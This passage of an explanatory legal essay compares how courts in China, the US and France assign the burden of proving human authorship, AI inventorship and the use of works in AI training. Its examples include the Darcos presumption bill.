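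A court in Changshu, in eastern China, protected another image in 2024. Its maker had revised his prompts in Midjourney and edited the result in Photoshop, and the court could examine the successive versions. In a later case from nearby Zhangjiagang, the designer of a butterfly-shaped children's chair lost after failing to reproduce the pictures or supply original records of how they had developed.

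The Beijing Internet Court applied the same reasoning in 2025 to a picture of a cat-shaped pendant. It ruled against the creator for failing to provide records of the creative process. MLex's *AI copyright dispute in China tests burden of proof for creators* (2025) describes the decision as a test of creators' burden of proof. The plaintiff had offered only a simulation of the process made after the dispute began. The original prompts and settings, the intermediate images, and evidence of which ones the plaintiff chose and changed would probably have sufficed, if they dated from when the picture was made.

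The court had good reason to reject the simulation. Anyone who finds a picture of a cat pendant online can write a prompt that produces a similar picture. An exact reproduction is much better evidence. Some generators start from a number called a seed, and the same seed, prompt, model and settings normally give the same picture. Someone who copied the image from a website is unlikely to know the seed.

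The pendant ruling is consistent with the same court's refusal to hold missing drafts against the user whose short post a platform had hidden. In that case the platform was accusing the user, whereas the pendant's creator was asking the court to enforce an exclusive right against others. He had also used software that could have saved the records.

### An illustrator accused of using AI

Suppose an illustrator registers a drawing of a fox in the United States as entirely her own work. A clothing company prints the drawing on shirts, and when she sues, the company responds that an image generator made it.

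If the company offers nothing else, the certificate is enough. But suppose it runs the fox through a detector that performs as well on drawings as the one that caught 99% of fakes and wrongly flagged three of 21 real images. That detector would be about seven times as likely to flag an AI-made drawing as a human-made one. If one disputed illustration in ten is AI-made, a flag raises the probability that the fox is AI-made to only about 43%. A judge might still accept the flag as some evidence against validity, and the illustrator would then have to persuade the court that she drew the fox. Her sketches or a layered file from her drawing program would normally be enough. If she kept only the finished picture, she would have to rely on her own testimony and perhaps that of a client who saw the drawing in progress.

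In China she would not need to register before suing. The law presumes that the person named on a work is its author unless there is evidence to the contrary, so the company's bare accusation would fail there too. If the company does produce evidence of AI use, she can admit it and show that her choices shaped the picture, an option American law does not give her.

| What the illustrator and the company can show | United States | China |
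|---|---|---|
| She has sketches and a layered file | She wins | She wins |
| She has only the finished picture; the company has only a suspicion | She wins on the certificate | She wins because her name is on the work |
| She has only the finished picture; the company has a valid signed record that a generator made it | She probably loses | She probably loses |
| She admits using a generator and has the prompts, settings and intermediate images | She keeps only her own edits and arrangement | She probably wins |

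The table assumes she tells the truth. If she denies using AI and the company then finds her prompts, she may lose her registration in the United States, and a Chinese judge would have little reason to believe her account of her creative choices.

### Who has to prove that a person invented something

A federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human can be an inventor on an American patent. Thaler had named his AI system, DABUS, as an inventor. The US Patent Office's guidance, revised in November 2025, treats AI as a tool like laboratory equipment. The guidance requires that a person conceived the invention, meaning that the person formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The 2024 version required a person to have contributed significantly to each claim, a test borrowed from disputes between human co-inventors.

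The Office presumes that the inventors named on an application are the right ones. Examiners rarely investigate further, and an applicant who used AI heavily will not have to explain how unless something in the file suggests that the named inventors are wrong.

The presumption becomes much stronger once the Office grants the patent. A challenger must then prove invalidity by clear and convincing evidence, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Microsoft v. i4i* (2011). If that standard means 75% certainty, a patent would survive a 70% probability that AI conceived the invention, though the same probability would defeat the copyright in a drawing.

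One justification for requiring clear and convincing evidence to invalidate a patent is that expert examiners have already checked it. That reasoning works for questions such as whether the invention is new, but examiners rarely check who conceived it. In *Microsoft v. i4i*, the Supreme Court accepted that evidence the Patent Office never considered may carry more weight with a jury. Evidence of AI involvement will usually be of this kind, so the burden may be easier to meet than it looks.

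Suppose a drug company asks an AI model for molecules that might block a certain protein. The model proposes 10,000, chemists make and test 50, and the company patents one. A rival that wants to sell the same drug argues that the model conceived the molecule. The company's chat logs might show that the model supplied the exact structure before any chemist had thought of it, or that a chemist altered the model's suggestion because she understood why it would fail. The rival can demand the logs during the lawsuit, but if the company deleted them years earlier as a matter of routine, the rival will probably lose.

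Patent owners can usually correct a mistake about inventors by adding the missing person. They cannot add a machine, so a finding that AI alone conceived the invention would invalidate the claim. Copyright owners have more reason than patent owners to keep records of AI use, because they may have to prove their own contributions. Patent owners do have some reason to keep laboratory notebooks, which also help in disputes with human rivals. The present burden of proof does not encourage patent applicants to record AI's part in their inventions, so lawmakers who want that evidence could require them to.

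### Proving that a developer trained on a work

The illustrator may also suspect that a developer used her drawings to train an image generator. She then has to prove it, but the developer holds the training data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of that data, but for material scraped from the web they need to list only the largest 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. An illustrator's personal website is unlikely to appear.

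American plaintiffs can demand the data once a lawsuit is under way, but French courts order such disclosure much less readily. In December 2025 Senator Laure Darcos and colleagues proposed a presumption instead. Under the Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), a court in a civil dispute would presume that an AI provider used a protected work if any indication made that use plausible, unless the provider proved otherwise. The rule would also apply to pending cases.

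The bill is not law. *Assemblée nationale* (Burnod, 2026) reports that the Senate passed it unanimously on 8 April 2026, but the National Assembly ran out of time to debate it in June. *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* (Burnod, 2026) reports that the Assembly's cultural affairs committee adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November. Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026) reports that the deputies ran out of time again the next day.

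The Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court and an adviser on legislation, found no constitutional obstacle to the bill. According to its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026), the bill presumes use of a work, not infringement, so the illustrator would still have to deal with the EU's exception for text and data mining. That exception lets developers copy material they can lawfully access unless its owner has reserved the right. The indication could be the system's output, a scientific article, or facts that emerged in a foreign lawsuit. A provider could ask for a court-appointed expert to examine its data while protecting its trade secrets.

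Maurel (2026), the deputy who reported on the bill, defends it in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles* as a substitute for the full transparency that only the EU can impose. He expects the presumption to make developers document their sources and buy licences before anyone sues. He answers the objection that it would flood the courts by arguing that litigation is expensive for artists, who have far less money than AI companies.

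Alexandre Rudoni, a lawyer, objects in Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) that nobody can prove that a particular work was not used "among billions of parameters". He confuses the model with its training data. A developer may be unable to find a drawing in the finished model, but it can search the data if it kept them. In 2025 the research institute Ai2 released a tool that takes seconds to find exact matches for a model's output in trillions of words of training text. Searching for resized or cropped pictures is harder, and a company that built its product on somebody else's model may have no data to search. The Conseil d'Etat answers that such a company can bring the model's developer into the case.

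Rudoni's objection to the trigger is stronger. Works of the same genre or period resemble each other, so a court that required little evidence could presume use in almost any case, and he predicts opportunistic lawsuits. Maurel would accept images "in the style of" an artist as an indication of use. But a generator can learn a style from imitators, so a similar style is weak evidence that the developer used one particular drawing. A long passage that a model reproduces word for word is much better evidence, unless other people have quoted it widely.

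The presumption of use would be easier to justify if it depended on whether the work was publicly available online. Suppose 1,000 illustrators bring claims over drawings they had posted for years, and the developer used the drawings of 800 of them, but nobody can show which. Presuming use would decide 200 claims wrongly, compared with 800 if no use were presumed. For drawings that never left a studio, presuming use would nearly always be wrong.

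In *Amendement N°AC4* (Bothorel, 2026), the deputy Éric Bothorel proposed deleting the bill's only article. He repeated the French bar council's arguments, including that presuming a developer used a work violates the presumption of innocence. That argument fails because the bill covers only civil disputes. The council's better argument is that European copyright law requires proof of where a copy was made. Presuming that a developer used a work does not establish that it copied the work in France. In Britain, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its main training claim against Stability AI in 2025 because it lacked evidence that the training had happened there.

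Industry groups also warned that some AI models could leave the French market, without naming any, according to *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (Boero, 2026). In *Droit d'auteur et IA*, a July 2026 column in Journal du Net, Philippe Schmitt argued that lawsuits had already moved from how AI systems are trained to what they produce. An illustrator may not need the presumption if a generator reproduces their drawing of a fox nearly unchanged, but one whose drawings were only used for training has no such evidence.

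Two narrower versions of the presumption would answer some of the objections. *Amendement N° AC8* (Bothorel, 2026) would limit it to owners who had reserved their rights, which would exclude many claims that the data-mining exception would defeat anyway. The European Parliament called in March 2026 for a presumption that applies when a developer has not been fully transparent. A developer could avoid that presumption by disclosing what it used, and the illustrator could look for her drawings before deciding whether to sue. The French bill also lacks the condition in American process-patent law that the claimant first make a reasonable effort to find out what process was used. Requiring the illustrator to ask the developer would take little effort, and an honest answer might end the dispute.
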